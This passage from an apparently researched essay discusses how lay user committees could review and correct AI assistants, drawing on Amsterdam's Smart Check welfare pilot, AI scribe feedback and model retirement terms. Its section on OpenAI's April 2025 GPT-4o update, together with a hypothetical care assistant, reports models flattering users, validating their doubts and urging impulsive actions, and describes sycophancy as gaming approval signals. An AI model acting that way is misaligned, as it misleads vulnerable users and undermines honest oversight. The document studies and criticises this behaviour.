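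For the second, they used records of 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders and simulated which rejected applicants would complain. They wanted to find groups in which people with healthy finances were unusually likely to be refused. With β at 1.2, the betting method raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who complained. The groups it identified first had a true risk roughly 1.65 to 1.7 times the average. With β at 1.8, it typically needed thousands of reports.

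The mortgage study also showed how reporting bias can mislead. In one simulation, the applicants in the worst financial position were the most likely to complain. A faster but less rigorous version of the test then flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 5% above normal.

At the reporting rate assumed earlier, the care association would receive about 26 reports a year. Even in the favourable example, collecting the 22 reports would take ten months, and detecting a problem like the one in the mortgage study would take many years. If 50 similar associations used the same model and pooled their reports, they would receive about 1,300 a year. The method therefore seems better suited to a national body or a federation of committees than to a single committee of nine people in one town, who would learn more from reading each report carefully.

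### What doctors reported about AI scribes

AI scribes turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a medical note. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a rare record of real user feedback, the comments that doctors in a large American hospital system left in one scribe's app. The data covered 50,123 appointments and 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors left written comments on 467 appointments, or 0.93%, and 415 of the 470 left none.

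Even so, the comments revealed important problems. The researchers removed 77 that were not about safety and used software to group the rest by topic. The largest group, 18.5% of the remaining comments, described problems with medicines, including misspelled names, wrong doses and vague instructions for gradually reducing a drug. Other comments described diagnoses the scribe had invented. The researchers treat the comments as signs that such errors occur, but do not estimate how often.

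Many notes presumably had nothing wrong with them, so the 0.93% is not the share of errors that doctors reported. A note without a report was not necessarily correct either, since a doctor could fix an error without reporting it. Care clients are less able to spot errors. The doctors had been at the appointment and could compare the note with what they remembered, while a client who asks about a housing allowance usually asks because he doesn't know the answer.

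A few people who report often can also skew the results. One doctor submitted 151 comments. The second-largest group, 17.2% of the safety-related comments, concerned sleep medicine, apparently because of a single sleep specialist. Limiting each doctor to ten comments did not remove this group. A committee should therefore count the different clients who report a problem as well as the reports themselves. It should also have a person check any reports the software leaves unsorted. The first attempt to group the scribe comments put 148 of them in a leftover category, although these clearly included safety problems.

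### Tests that users run themselves

Users can also look for faults themselves. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla gave YouTube users a browser extension, RegretsReporter, for reporting videos they regretted watching. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. A similar project, FairFare, collects pay data from rideshare drivers. It has helped them organise and has influenced legislation.

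The paper also describes research by DeVos and colleagues in which participants looked for harmful behaviour in algorithms. Some were unsure whether what they had found counted as harm, especially when they didn't know how other people had experienced the system. Committee members could help one another by comparing experiences, since a client who thinks she misunderstood an answer may learn that three others misunderstood it the same way.

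Users of an assistant could write test conversations in which someone plays an invented client. Most research of this kind still relies on professionals. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues evaluated VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Clinicians wrote ten profiles of simulated users with different levels of risk and openness. Three AI models each played every profile with each of three chatbots, producing 90 conversations. Three clinicians then rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user towards human help, gave suitable support and respected its limits as an AI.

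The clinicians largely agreed with one another, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An AI judge using the same scoring guide agreed more closely with their consensus, at 0.81. This suggests that software can apply clinicians' criteria to more conversations than clinicians could read. It does not show that the criteria cover everything that matters to users, or that the simulated users behave like real ones. The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. People with lived experience of mental health problems or suicidal thoughts commented on the test but did not write the profiles. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that ran the study.

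Each conversation also ended after at most 20 turns or 4,000 words, so the test could not detect harm that develops over weeks.

Parks (2025), in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, argues that patients should help set the criteria and rate conversations, because professionals who imitate patients will miss many of the ways a chatbot can go wrong. One patient quoted in the article gets good results from therapy chatbots because she knows the therapists' vocabulary, but she would not trust the same chatbots with an average user. Parks worked for Unmind, which makes such a chatbot, and the article does not report a trial. It is still unknown whether tests written by patients find faults that clinicians' tests miss.

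The care association's committee could try it cheaply. Members could write 30 short conversations in the words clients use, including vague questions, wrong names for benefits and changes of subject. The association would run them on its own assistant, with its own documents and an invented client's memory notes, whenever it or the developer changed something. It should run each conversation many times, because the same question can produce different answers. A single run would usually miss a fault that appears once in 20 attempts, but about 60 runs would have a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

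The call about the tablets could become one of these tests, with an invented client whose prescription changes on Tuesday and who asks about it on Wednesday. Every member could read the whole conversation, since it would contain no real person's private information.

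## Whether lay members can judge a technical system

Suppose the developer sends an engineer to explain the conflicting answers about the tablets. She tells the committee that a nurse had entered the new time, but the assistant still found the old note because its search index had not updated. She adds that a change next week will cut such errors by 80%. None of the nine members knows what a search index is or can check the 80% figure, but several know what it is like to hold a tablet and be unable to remember whether they have already taken one.

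Judging a technical system draws on three kinds of knowledge. The first is how the system works, including which parts produce an answer and what would change it. The second is how well it performs, including how often it goes wrong, for whom, and whether the alternative is any better. The third is how its errors affect people. People often have one kind without the others. The engineer cannot say how many clients were given two different times until somebody counts them, and a pharmacist can explain what a double dose does without knowing anything about software.

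### The objection from ignorance

Someone who doubts that users belong on such a committee might argue as follows:

1. A person can judge a technical system only if she understands how it works.
2. Most users of an AI assistant do not understand how it works.
3. So most users cannot judge it.
4. So a committee of users should leave the decisions to experts.

Most users do not understand how an assistant works, and even the developer's engineers usually cannot say exactly why a large model produced one sentence rather than another. But there is much less reason to think that judging a system requires understanding its workings. A tenant can tell that a lift keeps stopping between floors without knowing anything about its motor, and she may know better than the lift engineer how that affects a neighbour in a wheelchair.

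A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Someone who does not understand how a system works may believe a false claim about its performance, or accept a fault as unavoidable when it could easily be fixed. She depends on other people's honesty and skill, which matters more for some questions than for others.

| Question before the committee | What members mainly need to know | Who could tell them |
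|---|---|---|
| Why did the assistant give two times for one tablet? | How it works | The developer, or an expert able to question the developer |
| Did last month's change reduce the errors? | How it performs | A tester who does not work for the developer |
| Should the assistant alert a nurse more often, at the price of more false alarms? | How it performs and what each kind of error costs | Testers for the numbers, clients and relatives for the costs |
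| Should an assistant do this task at all? | What its errors cost and how the alternative performs | Clients, relatives, home helpers and testers |

### Amsterdam's Participation Council and Smart Check

An unusually well-documented case of lay people reviewing an algorithm comes from Amsterdam's welfare office. The algorithm, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), gave each welfare application a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the city's investigators, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check was not an AI assistant and did not converse with applicants.

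Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined Amsterdam's welfare AI project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their account, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), describes a model that the city trained on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit them at home, sometimes without warning, while payments are on hold. More than half of investigations into applications found no wrongdoing.

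The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent such debts rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes a procedure in which one employee would check each flagged application, a second would then investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

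The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. It advised the city on work and income, whether or not the city had asked. One long-serving member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found a group called Women on Welfare in the late 1970s.

According to Openresearch.amsterdam, which gives the city's side, the Smart Check team made a detailed presentation to the council at the end of 2021. It covered the algorithm's purpose, the data and factors it used, an analysis of bias and the effect on staff's work. Two more meetings followed. Van der Vliet recalled that members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

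In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Its main objections were that variables such as year of birth would discriminate, that the city would process a great deal of personal data to find few irregularities, and that it was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The council wrote that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

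The city used the council's comments to reduce the number of variables and remove some that could introduce bias, including age. But it continued with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved.

In May 2022 the city ran its first model on applications from the previous year and had experts recheck the ones it flagged. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

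To correct the model, the city gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less. In a new test, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. The city also found the model 20% more accurate than its caseworkers and decided to try it on live applications.

### Two accounts of the pilot

The pilot ran until August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The city says it began in April and Lighthouse Reports says June, but they disagree more about the results.

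Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and that false positives (applications flagged without good reason) decreased, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The press investigation found that the model flagged more applicants than before and was no better than a caseworker at identifying those worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Applicants with children fared worse too, though the city had not checked for this.

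The press account is better supported. City staff ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on the city's own data, and Lighthouse Reports published the aggregate results and its code. Openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures, and its favourable summary resembles the results of the tests before the pilot, so it may describe those by mistake. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it had to trust the city's numbers and that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Comparisons between the model and caseworkers are also uncertain, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. But in both accounts, the project ended because the city could not rule out discrimination.

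Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The city council endorsed his decision on 17 April 2024, two months after the final evaluation was presented to a council committee. Openresearch.amsterdam dates that presentation to "February of 2023", but the year must be 2024, because the pilot had not started by February 2023 and the evaluation took place at the end of that year. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, which conflicts with the newsroom's own technical account and is probably a mistake.

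The city council had abolished the Participation Council before that vote, on 24 January 2024. In its published decision, the city explained that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly, but gave no details (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It said it would consult organisations representing benefit recipients until it had prepared a new system. The proposal to abolish the council dates from 12 December 2023, weeks after the pilot's cancellation. There is no evidence that the abolition and the cancellation were connected, and by then the alderman agreed with the Participation Council's conclusion.

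### How well the council judged

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved Smart Check. "There was too much emotion in that group about the whole process," he said of its attitude to the benefit system. He thought members were very scared of another scandal.

The members had reason to be afraid. A national algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents who received childcare benefits, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Fear based on such events partly reflects knowledge of the harm errors can do. Members also gave arguments that people who didn't share their fear could check. The figure of 3% roughly fits the city's own numbers, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and more than half of investigations found nothing.

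When fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate system produces many false accusations. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and an algorithm catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones, so four in five of the people under suspicion would have done nothing wrong. These accuracy figures are invented, but the council's point holds for a wide range of them, and people can make that point without knowing how the algorithm works.

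Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who advised the city, like the council, recommended ending the project. He argued that reweighting the data might reduce bias against migrants overall while leaving migrant women worse off, and that such combined effects would be hard to detect. Deloitte and de Zwart both had technical knowledge but reached opposite conclusions.

However, the failed pilot does not prove that the council judged well. Van der Vliet said that members had distrusted the project from the start, and people who oppose every version of a system will be right whenever it fails. The council objected to the use of age, but the pilot showed bias by sex, nationality and parenthood. Stopping Smart Check also sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Van der Vliet said that recipients had always known about the caseworkers'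 bias. But the council would have needed figures on both Smart Check and the caseworkers to decide which was worse, and only the city could produce them.

The council was also absent when the city faced a choice that suited its members. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 35% | 53% |
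| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 14% | 18% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 40% | 33% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 26% | 44% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to be innocent. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

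An expert has to calculate these figures and explain why no model can equalise them all, but expertise does not settle which kind of unfairness matters most. Someone who has had an investigator in her home could help answer that question, provided the expert presented the choice as plainly as the table does. The council had stopped engaging with the project after six months, so officials decided how to rebalance the model without the council's input. Members who believed that the algorithm violated people's rights had good reason not to help improve it, but by withdrawing they lost their say in how it treated applicants.

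### What is different about an assistant

Part of the Amsterdam experience applies to AI assistants. Lay members understood a technical briefing well enough to find variables worth removing. They also asked whether the system was worth having at all, which bias tests do not measure. The case also supports reviewing systems after release, because the model that had passed its tests developed the opposite bias on live applications.

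Smart Check was easier to inspect than an AI assistant, though. Its designers chose that kind of model because people can see how each factor contributes to the score. The council could find year of birth in the list of factors and object to it. An assistant has no list of factors from which someone could delete age, and it may still infer a client's age from a remark about her great-grandchildren.

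Members could instead look for the same problem by comparing the assistant's answers to two versions of a question about a housing allowance. The versions would differ only in a detail that suggests the client's age, with one client mentioning her great-grandchildren and the other her night shifts. If the assistant consistently tells only the younger woman how to appeal, the committee has found unequal treatment without examining the model's internals. Because an assistant's answers vary, members would have to repeat both versions many times to establish this. They could also ask the assistant why it answered as it did, but its explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

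Updates make the committee's knowledge outdated. In Amsterdam, outsiders could compare the first model with the reweighted one. But the care association's developer might change its model without telling anyone, so a finding from March may no longer be true in April. This is another reason to keep a log of changes and repeat tests, which help members judge whether a fault is gone even if they do not understand the changes.

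Lay people can judge an assistant more easily than a risk score in one respect, because the assistant's output is ordinary language. Most applicants cannot interpret a score of 0.58, but any client can read a reply about her pension and say whether she understands it. *Think FAST*, a framework for evaluating AI health coaches, relies on this. Its reviewers need training and skills in coaching or patient support, but no familiarity with software or machine learning. Its designers have not yet validated it or tested whether different reviewers reach the same verdict.

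### Briefings, training and plain documents

The best evidence that briefings help comes from two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how 36 people without special knowledge of AI spent five days hearing expert witnesses, questioning them and deliberating. Some witnesses argued for a position and others gave neutral accounts. Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias, and each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses.

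The jurors then chose between three imaginary systems. The first was less accurate than human experts but explained its decisions fully, the second matched the experts and gave partial explanations, and the third beat the experts but gave no explanation. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the third system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. One group compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. In a criminal justice case, only eight jurors chose the third system, and 15 preferred the first.

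Whether the jurors favoured accuracy or transparency depended on what was at stake for the person concerned. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that the public may value explanations in health care less than professionals often assume. The juries had an easier task than a committee would, because the organisers told them how accurate each system was, whereas a committee would have to find out whether such figures were true. The jurors were also volunteers, chosen from 451 applicants for 36 places, and were somewhat better educated than the English population.

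Evidence on longer training is weaker. Some members of Stanford's patient panel had long careers in computer science, according to Stanford HEAL-AI, so it is hard to tell what the panel's AI training contributed. The panel also relies on non-technical knowledge. Stanford Law School quotes Michelle Mello, who helped develop the programme, as saying that patients with long experience of the hospital can point out problems in the routines around an AI tool. Patients do not have to write technical recommendations, because ethicists analyse transcripts of the discussions and combine them with what clinicians and developers say.

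Plain-language documents are necessary, and Openresearch.amsterdam describes making the project understandable as an important challenge for the Smart Check team. But whoever simplifies a document also decides what to leave out. *Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center* discusses a study in which AI rewrote hospital discharge summaries for patients. The new versions omitted the content needed to evaluate five of the original learning objectives. If the association used an AI system to shorten a test report for its committee, somebody would have to compare the two versions.

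A document can also be clear but out of date. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check lists the algorithm as out of use, and the city last changed the entry in September 2025, but it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the old procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics. A lay reader would understand that claim but have no way of knowing that the pilot had undermined it.

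### An expert who works for the committee

German law gives some lay representatives a right to technical help. Since 2021, section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council, which a company's employees elect, has to assess the introduction or use of AI to do its job. The employer pays for the expert. Previously, the council had to show that it needed one, and the employer could dispute this. The two sides still have to agree on the person, the task and the fee, and a labour court can decide if they don't agree.

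The right belongs to employees, so a care association's home helpers might be able to use it but its clients could not. The Act also exempts religious communities and their charitable institutions, which run many German care services. The existence of the right does not show that it has improved works councils' decisions about AI. But it does prevent an operator from claiming that the system is too simple to need an expert and then dismissing members' objections because they are not experts.

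The cost of hiring an expert is manageable. Amsterdam spent roughly €500,000 developing Smart Check and paid Deloitte another €35,000. An expert who charged the care association €1,000 a day for ten days a year would cost €5 per client annually. The committee should choose the expert, and the association should not be able to end her contract because it dislikes her findings.

Members would still have to decide whether to believe her. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Lay people can rarely assess a technical argument directly, but they can check whether other experts agree, what interests each expert has, and how often each has been right. Goldman thought a track record may be the best evidence available to them. The committee could build one by writing down the engineer's prediction that errors will fall by 80% and asking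 its own expert for the actual figure two months later. If members did this for every promised fix, after a year they would know whose forecasts to trust.

### Mixed panels and Mayo Clinic's separate boards

Another option is to put experts and users on the same panel. *An example of governance for AI in health services* describes a New Zealand health service that set up a representative governance group and developed a framework for reviewing AI. The framework drew on patient surveys and principles of Māori control over data, and the service refined it by reviewing AI proposals. Shared panels let members get questions answered in the same meeting, but users may be left out of the leading positions, as patients tend to be on American health centre boards.

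Some cities leave users out altogether. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, which advises on algorithms and began work in August 2022, consists of academic experts led by a professor of public innovation. Such a board can question a developer about how a system works and performs, but it would have to ask someone else how an investigation affects a family on benefits.

Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has separate boards for lay opinion and specialist review. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues, 2024) describes the clinic's Health Data and Technology Advisory Board, whose members are patients and other local people with varied experience of health care and technology. Researchers, clinicians and administrators can present a project to the board and hear its members' opinions and concerns. The other board, made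 up of specialists in medicine, data science, ethics and implementation, examines a tool's technical performance and whether it fits the way staff work.

The patient board has also developed its own evaluation framework, a set of topics that matter to patients and the community when they assess an AI project. This helps because the presenter usually decides what a briefing covers. With its own list, a board can notice that a presentation has covered accuracy and cost but left out what happens when the tool is wrong. Members can also ask the same questions about every project and compare the answers.

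Stroud and colleagues work at Mayo Clinic and say that they are not offering its arrangements as best practice. They do not report what the board has advised or whether any project changed as a result. The board can only advise, and it hears about projects that staff bring to it, so it might never discuss a tool that nobody chose to present. There is also little wider evidence on patients' involvement in technical work. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a systematic review of projects in cancer care, found that patients mostly took part early and in design, and had limited involvement in the parts specific to AI.

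For the care association, two full boards would be excessive. Its nine members could instead meet alone for the first half hour, agree on their questions, and then call in their own expert and the developer's engineer together. If the expert and the engineer disagreed about the search index, the members could ask each what test result would prove them wrong, and have someone run that test before the next meeting.

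## What can be corrected in an assistant, and by whom

If the test shows that the engineer is right about the search index, the association can delete the outdated note that afternoon, but it could not have repaired a fault in the model. Before the committee demands a correction, it needs to know who can make it and what else the change might damage. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Correction | Who can make it | Time needed | What else it may break |
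|---|---|---|---|
| Warning users | Operator or developer | Hours to days | Clients may forget the warning, or stop trusting correct answers |
| Changing the operator's instructions | Operator | Minutes to write, days to test | Replies on unrelated subjects |
| Removing a document | Operator | Hours, or longer if a copy stays in the index | Correct answers that relied on the same text |
| Tightening a filter | Whoever runs the filter, often the developer | Days | Harmless conversations, such as a widow talking about death |
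| Adding a route to a person | Operator | Weeks, if it has to find staff | Other work those staff were doing |
| Returning to an earlier model | Developer, or the operator if the old version is still on offer | A day to a week | Improvements made since, while old faults return |
| Retraining | Developer | Weeks to months | Behaviour that nobody meant to change |
| Withdrawal | Operator for its own clients, developer for everyone | Minutes to hours | Reminders and anything else clients rely on |

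Quick corrections are less dependable than they look. Warnings take the least effort, but *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* points out that a warning about flattery tends to fail when people need it, because they forget it or assume the present conversation is an exception.

Removing a document can also fail to correct an answer. In a guide to chatbots that answer from documents, Microsoft explains that deleting the original file does not automatically delete the copy in the search index. If an operator adds a new version without deactivating the old one, the assistant may find both and combine them. The association could delete last year's leaflet on housing allowance and the assistant could still give clients last year's rule. The committee should therefore ask to see the corrected answer, not just confirmation that the file was deleted.

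A single instruction can do damage that tests miss. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic instructed its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic reversed the change after four days. Other changes had already caused faults for different groups of users, and together the faults looked like a general, uneven decline. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first it could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the faults. The care association might also ask for shorter replies to help clients with dementia, and find that answers about benefits now leave out the appeal deadline.

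### When the fault lies in the model

Suppose several relatives report that the assistant agrees with whatever a worried client says. One client told it that his tablets were making him ill, and it praised him for listening to his body. The committee asks the association to stop the assistant from doing this.

The association can find out roughly where the fault lies by changing one part at a time. It could run an invented version of the conversation without the memory notes, then without the documents, and finally without its own instructions. If the assistant still agrees with everything, the model is the likely cause. If the fault disappears when the memory notes are removed, they probably contribute to it. This test may not identify the cause, because the parts can interact, but it requires no access to the model's internals.

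If the model is the cause, the association can add an instruction to mention the duty nurse whenever a client wants to stop a medicine. That may help with medicines but do nothing for the client who wants to cut off his daughter. To get the model itself fixed, the association has to ask the developer, which may have thousands of other customers and may reply that the association's instructions were badly written. The committee could then spend months passing messages between the two while each blames the other.

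### Contracts and fixed versions

The association has the most influence before it signs the contract. It could ask for a named contact at the developer, a deadline for answering the committee's questions, and permission to share test results with the committee. It should also ask for notice of every change that could affect replies, including changes to filters. The dispute between Cass and NEDA over Tessa showed that a general clause allowing changes is not a substitute for notice.

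A small association probably could not negotiate such terms, but some standard terms already help. An operator can often choose a model version that stays the same until the supplier retires it. Microsoft, which sells access to models from several developers, says that the weights (the numbers produced by training) of its generally available models do not change and that security patches do not affect replies. Most of these models last 18 months. Microsoft gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and does not grant extensions.

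When Microsoft retires a model, the operator can also choose whether to let Microsoft move the assistant to a replacement. If the operator refuses, the assistant stops working. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved operators on its standard service to GPT-5.1. An association that missed the notice could have given its clients a different assistant overnight without deciding to.

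Terms vary between suppliers:

- Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests to the old model fail. Customers who reach its models through a cloud company have to check which dates apply to them.
- OpenAI promises operators at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire preview models after about two weeks. Its own list gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. OpenAI allows itself shorter periods for safety or compliance reasons, but does not say whether either applies here.

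Sixty days is little time for a committee that meets monthly. If the committee ran each of its 30 test conversations 60 times on the replacement, it would have 1,800 conversations to judge. At a minute each, that would take 30 hours, nearly all the paid time its members have in a month. Software could sort the conversations first, but the committee would still need to learn of the retirement on the same day as the association.

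An operator that stays on a fixed version of a model also keeps its faults and misses later improvements until it changes model. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, to recognise signs of distress more accurately. Most operators cannot do this kind of training themselves. Some developers let operators train an adapted copy of a model on their own examples, but OpenAI is closing its self-service option, and even existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027.

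### Several operators, one committee

Fifty care associations that use the same model could set up a joint committee, with one member from each local committee. The proposal is untested, but it would make faults easier to locate. If 40 associations that give the model different instructions report the same flattery, the cause is probably the model. If only one association reports it, that association should check its own set-up first.

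A joint committee could also let associations share the cost of tests and negotiate one contract. Its bargaining power would depend on the supplier. Fifty associations of this size would have 100,000 clients, which might be most of the business of a small company that builds assistants for home care, but only 0.02% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The joint committee would also be further from the clients, and could easily leave a problem that matters only to the deaf clients of one association off its agenda. Local committees would still have to deal with instructions, documents and the duty nurse. The next section discusses whether anyone could legally compel the developer to act.

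### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders rarely learn how a developer decides to correct a model. OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update is an exception, because the company published two accounts of it in the same week.

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. But the model flattered people. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

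The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this probably happened. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals reflect such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

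OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new version did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some staff who tested the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried about its tone and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the good test and trial results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

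By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes a week of complaints, but the rollback began somewhat sooner, four days after the release began.

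OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let more people test models before release, and explore "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. In the longer account, it added that behaviour problems could now block a release even when the figures looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

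Judging by its release notes, OpenAI seems to have only partly kept its promise about announcements. It has published many more notices, and one for a voice update in June 2025 lists known limitations, but five about its Instant models between January and May 2026 list none. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time because users seemed to prefer faster replies, and accidentally also shortened it in a setting meant for harder questions. It mentioned neither change in the notes until 4 February, when it corrected the mistake.

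### Why counting approval is not review

A thumbs-up records how one person felt about one reply while reading it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit its raters' quirks instead of giving better replies. The client the assistant praised for distrusting his tablets would probably have pressed thumbs-up, but a reviewer would want to know whether he stopped taking them and whether anyone told the nurse.

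The case is awkward for the idea of a user committee, though, because users liked the update and staff doubted it. If nine clients had tried both versions for ten minutes and voted, they might well have chosen the flattering one. A committee would have to do something the trial did not, such as use a new version for several weeks, hear from relatives, and ask the uneasy testers what bothered them. It could also ask for a delay while someone looked into those concerns, which the testers apparently had no power to impose.

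### Protection from corrections

Users may also need protection from the corrections themselves. The campaign to keep GPT-4o showed how much people can lose when a developer replaces a model they rely on. Anthropic concedes in its advice to users that no workaround fully restores a retired model's character. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* cites a study of an AI companion's online community, where the share of posts about mental health rose roughly fivefold after the developer changed the companion's behaviour without telling users.

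The paper argues that a developer who invites people to rely on an assistant owes them good faith when revising it, which limits the acceptable reasons for a revision. It gives the example of a developer who makes an assistant contradict users more often for their own good. The developer expects to lose business, announces the change in advance and explains it honestly. Users can still object that they never agreed to let the developer decide what was good for them. The paper compares this developer to a trustee who invests competently but lets her own ideology guide her choices.

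The paper derives several requirements for material revisions from this. The developer should review each revision against what users have come to rely on, document the reasons for it, and keep that record so that users, outsiders and regulators can examine it later. A revision based mainly on the developer's view of users' welfare needs a stronger justification, and the developer should offer users a choice of settings where possible. Users should take part in governing revisions that affect an established user base, "where feasible". The paper does not specify how, and a user review board is one possible answer.

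Each party owes these duties for the parts of the assistant it controls. In the care association, the developer would owe clients reasons for changing the model, and the association would owe them reasons for rewriting the model's instructions. But the paper deals with people who use an assistant voluntarily, and leaves open what follows when users depend on an institution, as these clients do. It also leaves for later how to handle conflicts between users' interests.

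Under the paper's argument, developers may make changes that the law requires, or that prevent abuse or protect children and third parties, provided that they disclose the changes and safety is the real reason. Changes that protect adult users from themselves are harder to classify. By the paper's standard, the October 2025 retraining to recognise distress would need the stronger justification unless some law required it. That seems demanding, since a person who is losing touch with reality is badly placed to authorise the correction. The paper partly addresses this by allowing independent reviewers to examine the developer's judgement about who can't see their own situation clearly. It still seems right for the developer to record why it made the change, because the retrained assistant may have kept sending some users to a helpline when they were only sad.

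### Urgent fixes

One objection is that safety fixes cannot wait for a committee. If the assistant starts telling clients on a Friday evening to double their tablets, nobody should have to gather five members for a vote before fixing it. OpenAI changed its system prompt late on a Sunday night, and NEDA took Tessa down within a day of receiving screenshots. Requiring consent first would have prolonged both harms.

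The committee can accept this and review the fix afterwards. The association or the developer would act at once, tell the committee within two days what it had changed and why, and bring evidence to the next meeting. Members would then decide whether to recommend keeping, changing or reversing the fix. If they had a consent right, the fix could lapse after 60 days unless they or an arbiter approved it. A safer substitute would be ready if the lapse would otherwise bring back a fault.

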